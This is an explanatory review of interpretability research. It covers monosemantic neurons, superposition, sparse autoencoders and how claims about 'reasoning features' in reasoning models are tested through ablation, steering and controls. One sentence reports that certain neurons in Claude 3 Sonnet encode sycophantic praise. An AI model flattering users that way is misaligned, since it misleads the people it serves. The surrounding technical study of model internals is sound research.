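# Monosemantic features and logical concepts in reasoning models

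## Single-concept features and reasoning models

A monosemantic feature is a unit inside a neural network that responds to only one human-recognisable concept. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does by studying its internal parts. Such a unit would be useful because its activity would show that the concept is present. Researchers have good candidates for concrete concepts such as French text. They disagree about whether reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, also contain single units for logical concepts such as negation, checking a result, or a conclusion that follows from its premises.

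Researchers have reported features for reflection, negation and other parts of reasoning. Others have found that many of these features respond to the wording of reasoning text, or have traced inference to sets of components that work together. On current evidence, single features can track some parts of reasoning, but nobody has proven that any of them tracks the logic itself.

### Neurons and the residual stream

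Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it keeps a vector, or long list of numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds its output to it. Attention layers carry information from one token position to another. Feed-forward layers, also called multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, work on each position separately.

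A neuron is one unit in an MLP layer. At each token, it computes a weighted sum of the residual stream, passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, and outputs a single number, its activation. One common function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so the activation is either zero or positive. Researchers also use "activation" for the vector of all these numbers at one layer.

That nonlinear function is why researchers expected individual neurons to have meanings. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out that an engineer could rotate the coordinates of a word embedding and adjust the weights that follow without changing what the model computes, so there is no reason to expect a single coordinate to have its own meaning. A function that acts on each neuron separately breaks this symmetry, which makes features more likely to line up with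 neurons.

Individual neurons often don't correspond to single concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) define a monosemantic neuron as one that activates for exactly one feature, where a feature is a property of the input that most people would recognise. They concede that much depends on what counts as one feature.

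### Superposition

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. This explanation assumes that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that the activation vector is the sum of the directions of all features present, each scaled by how strongly that feature is present. A layer with 512 neurons could hold only 512 features if their directions had to be perpendicular, but it can hold many more if they only need to be nearly perpendicular.

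Two neurons can represent five features if the neurons are the axes of a plane and the features are arrows of length 1 from the centre, spaced 72 degrees apart. When one feature is on at full strength, a reading along its own arrow gives 1. A reading along either neighbour's arrow gives 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees), a false signal called interference, since neither neighbour is present. The network can remove it by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero, which leaves the true feature at 0.69 and the other four at zero. But if the two features on either side of an inactive one are on together, their false signals add up to 0.62, and the subtraction no longer removes them. So this arrangement works well only when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time.

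If the first neuron's axis points along the first feature's arrow, the neuron gives 1 for that feature and 0.31 for each of two others. A researcher who sees a value of 0.31 cannot tell from this neuron whether the first feature is weakly present or one of the other two is fully present. The layer contains this information only in the combined values of its neurons.

Elhage and colleagues showed that a network can learn to store more features than it has dimensions. They generated artificial feature vectors $x$ and trained a small network to compress them to fewer numbers, $h = Wx$, and then reconstruct them as $x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$. With five features, two dimensions and features that were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, it stored additional features, no longer all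 at right angles, but a version without the ReLU never did this.

Real language models show something similar. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all respond to the phrase "social security", but each also responds to many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly. The sum of the three neurons' activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination the researchers observed.

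Superposition forces polysemanticity, since a layer with more features than neurons must give some neurons more than one, but polysemanticity can also arise without superposition. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists several ways this can happen. The simplest is two features at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons, so that each neuron responds to both. Bricken and colleagues add another. Suppose a model has one on/off neuron and faces four equally common situations, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires for one situation only, the model gets that one right and guesses among three the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for two situations, the model always guesses between two, for a lower loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so training favours the neuron with two meanings.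 Bricken and colleagues had tried to build language models without superposition, and gave up partly because the neurons stayed polysemantic.

The toy settings behind these results also differ from real text. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) observes that researchers have mostly studied superposition with sparse, uncorrelated features. The assumption that features are uncorrelated is likely to fail in written reasoning, because the word "therefore" tends to appear where a conclusion is drawn.

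### A score for monosemanticity

How monosemantic is a given neuron? Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, give a rough score. Number the features from 1 to $N$. For each feature $j$, feed the network an input in which only that feature is present, at strength 1, and record the neuron's activation $a_j$. Write $a_{\text{top}}$ for the largest of these activations, and $a_j^{+}$ for $a_j$ with any negative value replaced by zero. The score is

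$$r = \frac{a_{\text{top}}}{a_1^{+} + a_2^{+} + \dots + a_N^{+} + \delta}$$

This is the neuron's strongest response to any feature, divided by the sum of its positive responses to all features. The constant $\delta = 10^{-10}$ prevents division by zero when a neuron never fires.

A neuron with responses 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 scores 0.9/1.0, or 0.90. One with responses 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 scores 0.5/1.2, or about 0.42. The two neurons above that shared five features each score about 0.62. Jermyn and colleagues call a neuron monosemantic only if it scores above 0.999, a threshold they admit is arbitrary. The neuron at 0.90 falls well below it, though most people would say it has one obvious meaning.

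The experiments used 512 features, compressed into 64 input numbers, and a layer of 1,024 neurons trained to recover the features. Runs that differed only in learning rate reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. In the run with the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each. Good performance on a task therefore doesn't indicate how readable a network's neurons are. Starting the neurons with a negative bias, which keeps weak inputs from activating them, moved training towards the readable solutions, although even the most readable networks kept roughly 64 highly polysemantic neurons.

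A large limitation of the score is that it requires the full list of features. The experimenters had that list because they made the data themselves, but nobody has one for a language model. Any claim that a unit in a language model responds to only one concept therefore covers only the texts that researchers have tested.

### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts are overlapping directions, researchers can look for those directions instead of reading individual neurons. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to express an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) describes the usual form of an SAE.

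The encoder comes first. It takes an activation vector $z$ with $d$ entries and turns it into a much longer vector $h(z)$ with $m$ entries, one for each item in the dictionary:

$$h(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(z W_{\mathrm{enc}} + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

Training has to make most of these entries zero. One way is to use an L1 penalty, a loss term proportional to the sum of all the entries. Another, called top-k, is to keep the $k$ largest entries at each token and set the rest to zero. A main reason for using top-k is that the L1 penalty also shrinks the entries that should stay large.

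The decoder then rebuilds the original vector. Each entry of $h(z)$ multiplies its own row of the matrix $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, and the results add up:

$$\hat{z} = h(z) W_{\mathrm{dec}} + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

With the L1 version, training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \|z - \hat{z}\|_2^2 + \alpha \|h(z)\|_1$$

The first term measures how far the reconstructed vector is from the original. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by $\alpha$. The dictionary entries still mix concepts when $\alpha$ is too low, and the autoencoder loses information when it is too high.

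The plane with five arrows shows why the penalty helps. Suppose the second feature is present at strength 2, so the two neurons have activations of 0.62 and 1.90. A dictionary that holds only the two neuron axes can reconstruct these activations exactly, with entries that sum to 2.52. A dictionary that holds the feature's own arrow can do the same with a single entry of 2. This makes the penalty smaller, so training tends to favor the arrow.

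An SAE feature is one entry of the dictionary, with an activation at each token (its value in $h(z)$) and a direction (its row of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$). Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512-neuron MLP of a one-layer transformer, and looked most closely at a dictionary of 4,096 features. Shu and colleagues describe the same procedure for a layer's hidden representation. If an autoencoder is trained on the residual stream, its features have directions in the residual stream.

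Training rewards a good reconstruction with few active entries. Nothing in the loss refers to meaning, but researchers hope that training will produce features that each represent a single concept. A person or another language model then reads the texts that activate a feature and names it. Bricken and colleagues were agnostic about whether a model is composed of such features or whether the features are a convenient description after the fact.

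In current writing, "monosemantic neuron" often refers to a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature, which can mislead readers. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (Yan, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) defines a neuron as a node in a neural network, then describes work that uses SAEs to detect "monosemantic neurons". Shu and colleagues write that certain neurons in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet encode sycophantic praise, and call this a feature in the same sentence. A neuron is part of the model, while an SAE feature is part of a second network trained on the model, and another training run may give a different set of features.

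### The turn from neurons, and back

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) recounts how, from 2017 on, researchers linked individual neurons in language models to sentiment, syntax, bias or particular strings of tokens, and critics replied that nobody could reduce a large model to the sum of such parts. Gurnee and colleagues carried out the most systematic study of single neurons in the period just before sparse autoencoders became the dominant method. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property off a model's activations, and allowed each probe only a handful of neurons, sometimes just one. Across more than 100 properties and seven models, they found single neurons that seemed to stand for French text or for Go code; the Go neuron fires on the keyword "return" in Go but in no other programming language. Setting one French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text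 by 8 per cent in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2 per cent in one with 6.9 billion. They also warned that a high detection score can mislead. One neuron had an F1 score (a measure that combines false alarms and misses) above 0.95 as a detector of paper titles, yet titles made up less than half of what activated it. The rest were section headings, which were too rare in the test data to lower the score much.

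Sparse autoencoders then became the default, and for about three years few people looked at neurons. That changed in October 2026, when Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its evidence. The most famous polysemantic neuron, in the image model InceptionV1, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata says that both have a pointed, V-shaped outline, and that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames. A neuron's activation has two poles, positive and negative. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of these poles have one main function.

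Press coverage compared this 90 per cent with the roughly 2 per cent of neurons that an OpenAI project interpreted in 2023. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, rightly objected that the comparison is not like for like, because the older number comes from GPT-2 XL. For that same model, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives 1.7 per cent then and about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons now. The increase is still large, though the newer work used better tools and a more generous definition of a single meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the definition is too generous, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. A neuron with "one main job, often with small related offshoots" would certainly not pass a threshold of 0.999.

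Other results from the same autumn pull in both directions:

- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, report that neurons are sparse, that short descriptions fit them, and that one can predict when they will fire.
- inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, asked how many neurons a model must keep at each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family the share falls from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent as models grow, but the number rises about twentyfold. Each neuron may be readable and there may still be too many to read.
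- *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) looked at transcoders, relatives of the SAE that imitate what an MLP layer does to its input. Some of their learned features simply track one neuron. The remaining features do represent many interpretable concepts that the neurons lack.

For logic, the most telling case comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). The paper examines what neurons add to the model's output and finds that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron is polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but its output has a single meaning, which is a word.

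### Four things a "logical feature" might track

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. These steps are called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. If asked whether 91 is prime, a reasoning model might write, "91 is odd and 3 does not divide it, so it looks prime. Wait, 7 times 13 is 91. Therefore 91 is not prime."

If someone finds a feature that is active in this passage but rarely in ordinary prose, and calls it a logical feature, the name could mean any of four things.

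1. A logical word. The feature is active at "therefore", "not" or "if", and it would be just as active at the "therefore" in a press release.
2. A logical operator, such as negation, which turns a statement into its denial. A feature for negation should be active for "91 is not prime" and also for "91 fails to be prime". It should stay silent at "91 is not only odd but also a product of two primes", where the word "not" denies nothing.
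3. A kind of step, such as checking. The feature is active while the model tests 7 times 13 against its earlier guess, and it would still be active if the model had left out "Wait".
4. The validity of an argument, that is, whether the conclusion must be true if the premises are.

Validity is the hardest of these to isolate. The argument "Every prime above 2 is odd; 91 is odd; therefore 91 is prime" is invalid, while "Every odd number above 2 is prime; 91 is odd; therefore 91 is prime" is valid, though its first premise is false. Both use nearly the same words and draw the same false conclusion at the same place. A feature for validity would have to activate differently on the two arguments, unlike a feature for the word "therefore" or for the step of concluding.

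The four also differ in how much computation the network must do before a unit can represent them. A feature's activation is one number at one token, and a logical word can be identified almost entirely from that token. To represent validity, the network must first use attention layers to bring the premises together at one position, then compare them with the conclusion. So a convincing feature for "therefore" is no evidence that a feature for validity exists.

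In ordinary traces, though, the four occur together, so a researcher who compares reasoning text with other text will find features for the combination. Gurnee and colleagues had the same problem when looking for neurons that represent politicians. A probe cannot distinguish a neuron for politicians from one for politics in general if the comparison texts contain only non-political names, or from one for people if they contain only random words. The comparison text determines which concept the experiment can isolate, and comparing against text without reasoning cannot separate a feature for checking a result from one for the word "wait".

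## How a claim about one feature is tested

Research on reasoning features usually has three steps. An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers first select a shortlist of candidates. They then read the passages where each candidate is most active and write a short description of it, such as "checks a result". Finally, they test the description, often with a single experiment. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, describe the standard experiment and argue that running it once is not enough. In this experiment, researchers add the feature's direction to the model's activations at one typical strength and check whether the output changes as the description predicts.

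Until someone tests it, the description is a guess, because several descriptions usually fit the same few passages.

### Contrastive selection

The shortlist usually comes from contrastive selection, which picks the features whose activations differ most between reasoning and non-reasoning text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, give a full recipe. They took 1,000 texts from each collection, in pieces of 64 tokens. Write $f_i(x,t)$ for the activation of feature $i$ at token $t$ of text $x$. For each text, they kept only the largest value:

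$$a_i(x) = \max_t f_i(x,t)$$

Taking the maximum makes the result less sensitive to the length of the text and to repeated words. It also means that one strongly activating token sets the value for the whole text.

The next step compares these values across the two collections using Cohen's d, a standard measure of how far apart two groups are:

$$d_i = \frac{\bar{a}_i^{R} - \bar{a}_i^{NR}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}, \qquad s_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{\frac{(n_R - 1)(s_i^{R})^2 + (n_{NR} - 1)(s_i^{NR})^2}{n_R + n_{NR} - 2}}$$

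Here $\bar{a}_i^{R}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{NR}$ are the feature's average values on reasoning and non-reasoning texts, $s_i^{R}$ and $s_i^{NR}$ are the standard deviations, and $n_R$ and $n_{NR}$ are the numbers of texts. The pooled standard deviation is a typical spread within a group, so a d of 1 means the two averages are one such spread apart. By convention, a d of 0.8 is a large effect, but the groups still overlap a lot. If both groups had bell-shaped distributions with equal spread and d were 1, a random reasoning text would have a higher value than a random non-reasoning text only about 76 per cent of the time.

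Ma and colleagues ranked every feature by d and kept the top 100. In their main experiments on three models, the average d of these 100 features ranged from 0.675 to 1.043. Other ways of ranking, such as comparing how often a feature is active, gave similar results.

As with the neurons for politicians, the comparison text limits what a high d can show. One of the reasoning collections was mathematics problems with worked solutions, while the comparison text came from a general collection of mostly web pages, so a feature for algebra rather than reasoning could easily be shortlisted.

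A hypothetical feature detects only the word "therefore". Its activation averages 4.0 on reasoning texts and 1.0 on other texts, with a pooled standard deviation of 3, so d is (4.0 − 1.0)/3 = 1.0, which would put it among the better candidates. If inserting "therefore" into each of the other texts raises their average to 3.4 and the spread stays at 3, the d between the edited texts and the originals is (3.4 − 1.0)/3 = 0.8. The word alone has then reproduced most of the separation, although the edited texts contain no more reasoning than before. The remaining gap of 0.6 between the averages need not come from reasoning either, because a feature's activation at a word can also depend on the words before it.

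### Changing the text

Token injection is the same experiment with a real feature. Ma and colleagues ranked tokens by the feature's average activation over every occurrence of each token in the reasoning texts. They then inserted the top three tokens into non-reasoning text, at the start, spread throughout, or in place of random words. They also tried inserting short phrases, and tokens together with the words that usually come before them.

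A large rise in activation shows that the words are enough to activate the feature without any reasoning, as Ma and colleagues found for many of their candidates. It doesn't show that the feature responds only to those words, since it could be active at "wait" and also at a check that the model makes without writing "wait". A small rise is also hard to interpret, because the feature may respond to a longer pattern of wording that three tokens don't reproduce.

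Paraphrasing is the opposite edit because it keeps the reasoning and changes the words. A feature for checking should stay active, and a feature for the word "wait" should become inactive. If the paraphrase accidentally drops the checking step, a true checking feature will also become inactive, so someone has to confirm that the reasoning is still there.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, used both kinds of edit. Their example of backtracking without its usual cue is "The route is blocked; let's return and try another". "Please wait by the entrance" has the cue but no backtracking. They measured how often a feature detected passages of the first kind and how often it ignored passages of the second kind. The second measure isn't enough alone, because a feature that is never active ignores every misleading cue. The backtracking features from two ordinary SAEs, which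 encode one token at a time, detected under 5 per cent of the passages without cues. A feature from an SAE that encodes the average activation of a whole passage detected 66 per cent, but it doesn't show at which token the backtracking happens.

Isolating validity requires minimal pairs, which are texts that differ only in the property under study. Removing cue words is not enough. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) built such pairs for grammatical properties such as singular and plural. The two arguments about 91 in the previous section are nearly a minimal pair for validity, but their first premises differ in word order. A researcher would need many such pairs, with the order varied, to conclude much from a difference in activation.

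### Probes

Brinkmann and colleagues added up the residual-stream vectors of all the tokens in a sentence at the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and trained probes to predict grammatical properties from the sum. If such a probe succeeds on new sentences, the information is present at that layer, but the model may not use it.

Brinkmann and colleagues then removed the SAE features that mattered in at least two languages and tested the probes again. The probes' average performance fell to 61 per cent, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it almost as much, to 64 per cent. This identifies the features that the probes depend on. To find out whether the model also depends on them, they changed the features while the model was translating, in another experiment.

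*The Culture Within* (2026) examined whether a model resists a contradictory cultural norm that appears in its context. Single SAE features predicted whether the model would resist far better than they controlled it. Switching the features on or off changed the wording of at least 83 per cent of the answers, so the small effect on resistance was not due to a failed intervention.

### Ablation

Ablation removes a feature and measures what the model can no longer do. If the feature has activation $f_i$ and direction $w_i$, the researcher subtracts its contribution from the residual stream $x$:

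$$x' = x - f_i w_i$$

If ablating a feature lowers performance, the model needed the feature for that task. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that ablation suggests necessity only on a distribution, meaning the kind of text that the researcher tested. A feature that a model needs for school algebra may be irrelevant to a legal argument.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, show why correlation cannot replace this test. They recorded a model's active features when it answered a question directly and when it answered after writing out its reasoning. Removing the features common to both runs lowered the probability of the model's answer. But when the two runs had similar features, a large drop was only 8 per cent more likely than usual.

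A feature may have a role even if suppressing it doesn't change the model's output, because other features may compensate. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three features in a small Qwen model that they could suppress one at a time without harming its recipes or its instructions for changing a tyre. When they suppressed all three together, the model kept the layout of a recipe but filled parts of it with meaningless codes.

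### Steering

Steering adds a feature's direction to the residual stream while the model writes. Ma and colleagues use this formula:

$$x' = x + \gamma f_i^{\max} w_i$$

Here $f_i^{\max}$ is the feature's highest activation on the reasoning texts and $\gamma$ is the strength. Setting $\gamma = 1$ adds as much of the feature as its strongest natural occurrence contributes. Other papers choose the amount directly, and those amounts are hard to interpret without knowing the residual vector's typical length. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used amounts up to 1,000 in Qwen, where the average length was about 1,577, and up to 10 in Llama, where it was 35.

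If steering changes the output, the added direction was sufficient to cause some change in that context, but this is much weaker evidence than showing that the feature represents the labelled concept. Suppose a feature only detects the word "wait", and adding its direction makes the model write "wait" more often. The model may then go back and check its work because it already tends to do so after that word. Ma and colleagues point out that such a result reflects the model's existing behaviour and doesn't show that the feature represents checking. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that steering can also bypass the computation that would normally activate the feature. Steering therefore provides little evidence about how the model arrives at a checking step by itself.

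The result can also depend on the steering strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen labelled one Qwen feature "AI self-disclaimer" because the passages that activated it most strongly contained sentences such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". Without steering, 87.5 per cent of answers to questions about the model's identity contained a disclaimer. Adding more of a true disclaimer feature should raise that share, or at least not lower it. At a strength of 500, the share fell to 34.4 per cent and the model began to write like a contemplative philosopher. At 1,000, none of the answers contained a disclaimer.

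### Controls

A sound test needs at least five controls: random features, random directions of equal norm (length), wording that wasn't used to select the feature, nonsense words, and a check that the output still has the proper form.

Comparing the chosen features with random ones tests whether the choice matters. Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, steered a Gemma model towards features that were more active when it solved mathematics problems in English. In Korean, accuracy rose from 49.2 to 52.4 per cent, while steering towards the same number of random features lowered it to 46.8. In Vietnamese, the chosen features raised accuracy from 48.2 to 51.8 per cent, but random features raised it slightly more, to 52.3. Without the random features for comparison, both results would seem to support the claim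 that these particular features matter, but only the Korean result does.

For ablation, the random features should be active in the text, since removing an inactive feature changes nothing. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) draws its random sets from active features and averages over three sets. A stricter control replaces the entire SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compares a trained dictionary with a random one that also has 131,072 entries and has a similar average number active per token. The paper also states in advance how well the random dictionary would have to do for the claim to fail.

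Researchers also steer with random directions of equal norm, because any large change to a model's activations can disturb it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tried 50 random directions, at a strength that distorted the residual stream about as much as suppressing their three features together. The meaningless codes appeared in 6 of 2,400 outputs with random directions and in 7 of 72 with the three features. The random directions still reduced the variety of words in the output by about a third. If the researchers had compared the steered model only with the unsteered one, they would have attributed to the features damage that any change of that size causes.

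Testing a feature on wording that was not used to select it guards against lucky selection. The Gemma SAEs that Ma and colleagues used have 16,384 features each, so some will separate any two samples of text by chance, or because a phrase recurs in one of them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses different sentence templates and words to choose, validate and test features. Wang, Yang and colleagues likewise fixed their features and detection thresholds before testing them on reworded text.

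Nonsense words can serve as a control in the injection test. Inserting any words into a text makes it odd, and a feature might respond to the oddness. If "florp" raises the activation as much as "therefore" does, the test gives no evidence that the feature responds to "therefore" in particular. Nonsense words can also remove the topic while keeping the logical form, as in "Every florp is a dax; this is a florp; therefore this is a dax". A feature for mathematics should be inactive on this text, while a feature for drawing conclusions should still be active.

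The output check matters because an intervention can lower a score without affecting the reasoning. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, suppressed the three most active features of a reasoning model, one at a time. The model became worse at formatting its mathematics and boxing its final answer, and in one case it also wrote longer and more repetitive text. A grader that looks only inside the box would count a correct but unboxed answer as a reasoning failure. Scores can also rise for the wrong reason, so Song and colleagues checked that their steered model still answered in the target language rather than switching to English.

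Automatic checks for broken text can miss a lot. The usual ones flag very short outputs and outputs that repeat a word or character many times in a row. They flagged none of the 96 answers at the strength where the disclaimer feature produced the philosopher, but only 12 passed a stricter check that also flagged repeated phrases.

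## The view that single features track steps of reasoning

Reasoning models repeat a small number of behaviours across mathematics, science and programming, such as rechecking a result, switching methods or expressing uncertainty. Researchers who hold this view argue that a behaviour that recurs across subjects probably has its own internal signal, and that an SAE can isolate it. If they are right, a feature for checking should be active when the model checks its work, and adding that feature should produce more checking. The feature should also be weak or missing in a model without reasoning training.

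This is a claim about kinds of reasoning step, so it doesn't require any feature to represent negation or to distinguish valid arguments from invalid ones.

### Ten words and a score

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) make this case in detail in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek trained on reasoning traces from its much larger model, R1. They first compared R1's traces with reference solutions to the same problems, ranked words by how much more often they occur in the traces, and removed most words that are common in books. They then chose ten of the remaining words by hand: "alternatively", "hmm", "maybe", "wait", "perhaps", "let me", "therefore", "however", "but" and "another".

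The list covers hesitation, contrast and conclusion but omits "not", "if" and "or", so the method could find a feature for a logical operator only by accident.

In an extended version of the paper, Galichin and colleagues tested whether these words matter to the reasoning by stopping the model from writing any of the ten. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, fell from 53.3 to 20.0 per cent. Banning the same number of random words from the traces lowered it only to 48.6 per cent, on average over ten draws. The gap was smaller on MATH-500, where accuracy fell from 93.2 to 86.6 per cent with the ten words banned and to 89.4 per cent with random words banned. This is decent evidence that the words contribute to the reasoning. It is weaker evidence about reflection in particular, because a model that can't write "Therefore" or "But" also loses ordinary ways of connecting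 sentences.

The next step was to rank the SAE's features by how much they concentrate around the ten words. Let $D_R$ be the activations at tokens near a listed word, from two tokens before it to three after, and let $D_{\neg R}$ be all the others. Write $\mu(i, D)$ for the average activation of feature $i$ over a set $D$. The score is

$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu(i, D_R)}{\sum_j \mu(j, D_R)}\, H_i^{\alpha} - \frac{\mu(i, D_{\neg R})}{\sum_j \mu(j, D_{\neg R})}$$

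The first fraction is the feature's share of all feature activation near the listed words, and the second is its share everywhere else. The factor $H_i$ measures how evenly the feature's activation is spread over the ten words. If $p_i(r)$ is the proportion that falls around word $r$, then

$$H_i = -\frac{1}{\log 10} \sum_{r} p_i(r) \log p_i(r)$$

This equals 1 when the activation is spread evenly across all ten words and 0 when all of it falls around one word. Galichin and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.7.

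Suppose a feature accounts for 0.20 per cent of the activation near listed words and 0.05 per cent elsewhere. If it responds evenly to all ten words, its score is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15 per cent. If it responds equally to just two of them, $H_i$ is 0.30, the first term shrinks to 0.086, and the score is about 0.04. If it responds only to "wait", the first term vanishes and the score is −0.05. ReasonScore therefore filters out detectors of a single listed word, but not a feature that responds to hesitant phrasing in general, whether or not the model is reconsidering anything. This matters in practice because Ma and colleagues could activate many contrastively selected features just by inserting words.

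### From 200 features to 46

Galichin and colleagues trained the SAE, which had 65,536 features, on layer 19 outputs from a billion tokens, half from ordinary chat and half from reasoning traces. They kept the 0.3 per cent of features with the highest ReasonScore, about 200, and read the passages that activated each one. Forty-six features met all three criteria: the feature's concept was reliably present whenever it was active, it was active in varied reasoning tasks, and it raised the probability of words that fit reasoning.

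They sorted what they saw into three behaviours: uncertainty (hesitation and provisional answers), exploration (weighing several possibilities), and reflection (returning to an earlier step). All three are kinds of reasoning step, though the last criterion for passing also involves the model's choice of words.

They also had GPT-4o name the features by comparing texts that the model wrote with each feature turned up or down. These names often differ from the ones people chose by reading each feature's passages. People named feature 61104 for uncertainty, but GPT-4o grouped it with features for conceptual depth. The name of feature 46691 changed from reflection to handling edge cases, and that of feature 25953 changed from exploration to self-correction, although GPT-4o had a separate group for exploring several methods. These descriptions don't contradict each other, but a feature with one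 clear meaning should get roughly the same name whether it is named by its causes or its effects.

### What steering did to accuracy

For the main test, Galichin and colleagues added one feature at a time at twice its highest natural activation. They tried all 46 on MATH-500. Nine raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 changed it little or lowered it by up to two points, and eight lowered it by up to four. They then tested those nine, plus one that shortened the traces, on AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The unsteered model scored 53.3 per cent on AIME 2024, 93.2 on MATH-500 and 50.0 on GPQA Diamond. The table gives the change from these scores in percentage points for each of the seven features they reported, with the change in average trace length in brackets.

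| Feature added | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3942 | +3.4 (−10%) | −0.2 (−13%) | −3.5 (−15%) |
| 4395, reflection | +3.4 (+19%) | +2.2 (+5%) | +2.0 (+8%) |
| 16441 | +6.7 (+13%) | +1.8 (+5%) | +4.0 (+5%) |
| 16778 | +3.4 (+14%) | +0.8 (+21%) | +1.0 (+14%) |
| 25953, exploration | +6.7 (+3%) | +1.0 (+8%) | +3.0 (+3%) |
| 46691, reflection | +3.4 (+13%) | +1.0 (+8%) | +4.0 (+1%) |
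| 61104, uncertainty | +13.4 (−3%) | +1.8 (−8%) | +3.0 (−5%) |

The abstract summarises this as a 2.2 per cent gain on benchmarks with traces 20.5 per cent longer. Both figures come from MATH-500, but from different features. Feature 4395 produced the 2.2-point gain and lengthened the traces by about 5 per cent. Feature 16778 produced a 0.8-point gain and lengthened them by 20.5 per cent.

Feature 61104, in the last row, had the largest gain on AIME 2024, yet it made the traces shorter on all three benchmarks. This suggests that the features don't help simply by making the model think for longer.

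It is unclear how much these gains prove. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a gain of 13.4 points is four problems. The features tested on MATH-500 had already been selected for doing well on it, so some of the gain there is likely to be luck. The comparison is with an unsteered model, not one steered along random features, the control that changed the interpretation of the Vietnamese results in the work of Song and colleagues. The accuracies are also reported as majority votes over four answers, but another table in the extended version gives the same three unsteered scores as accuracy on a single attempt. If the second label is right, part of every gain could come from voting.

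The changes in length are harder to dismiss, but they fit features for hesitant wording about as well as they fit features for kinds of reasoning step, since a model that writes "wait" tends to go on and check something.

### Before and after reasoning training

Based on these papers, I think the comparison with a model that lacks reasoning training is a better argument than the steering.

Galichin and colleagues trained an SAE on the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, with ordinary web text. They then continued its training with reasoning text, with the reasoning model, or with both, and counted how many of the 46 features had a close match each time (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between directions). With web text, no features had a match in either model. With reasoning text, 4 per cent had a match in the base model and 60 or 51 per cent had one in the reasoning model, depending on the order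 in which they changed the text and the model.

The reasoning model's zero on web text means little, because an SAE learns a feature only if its training text activates it. The comparison between 4 and 60 per cent is more informative, because both models processed the same kind of text, with the same "wait" and "therefore" in it. A feature that only detects such words should appear in both models, but most of these features did not.

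There are other explanations. The SAE behind the higher figure had one more round of training. Galichin and colleagues also concede that a feature's direction may rotate during fine-tuning, which would make an old word detector look like a new feature. Even with the right model and the right text, 40 per cent of the features failed to reappear, so the matching misses many features.

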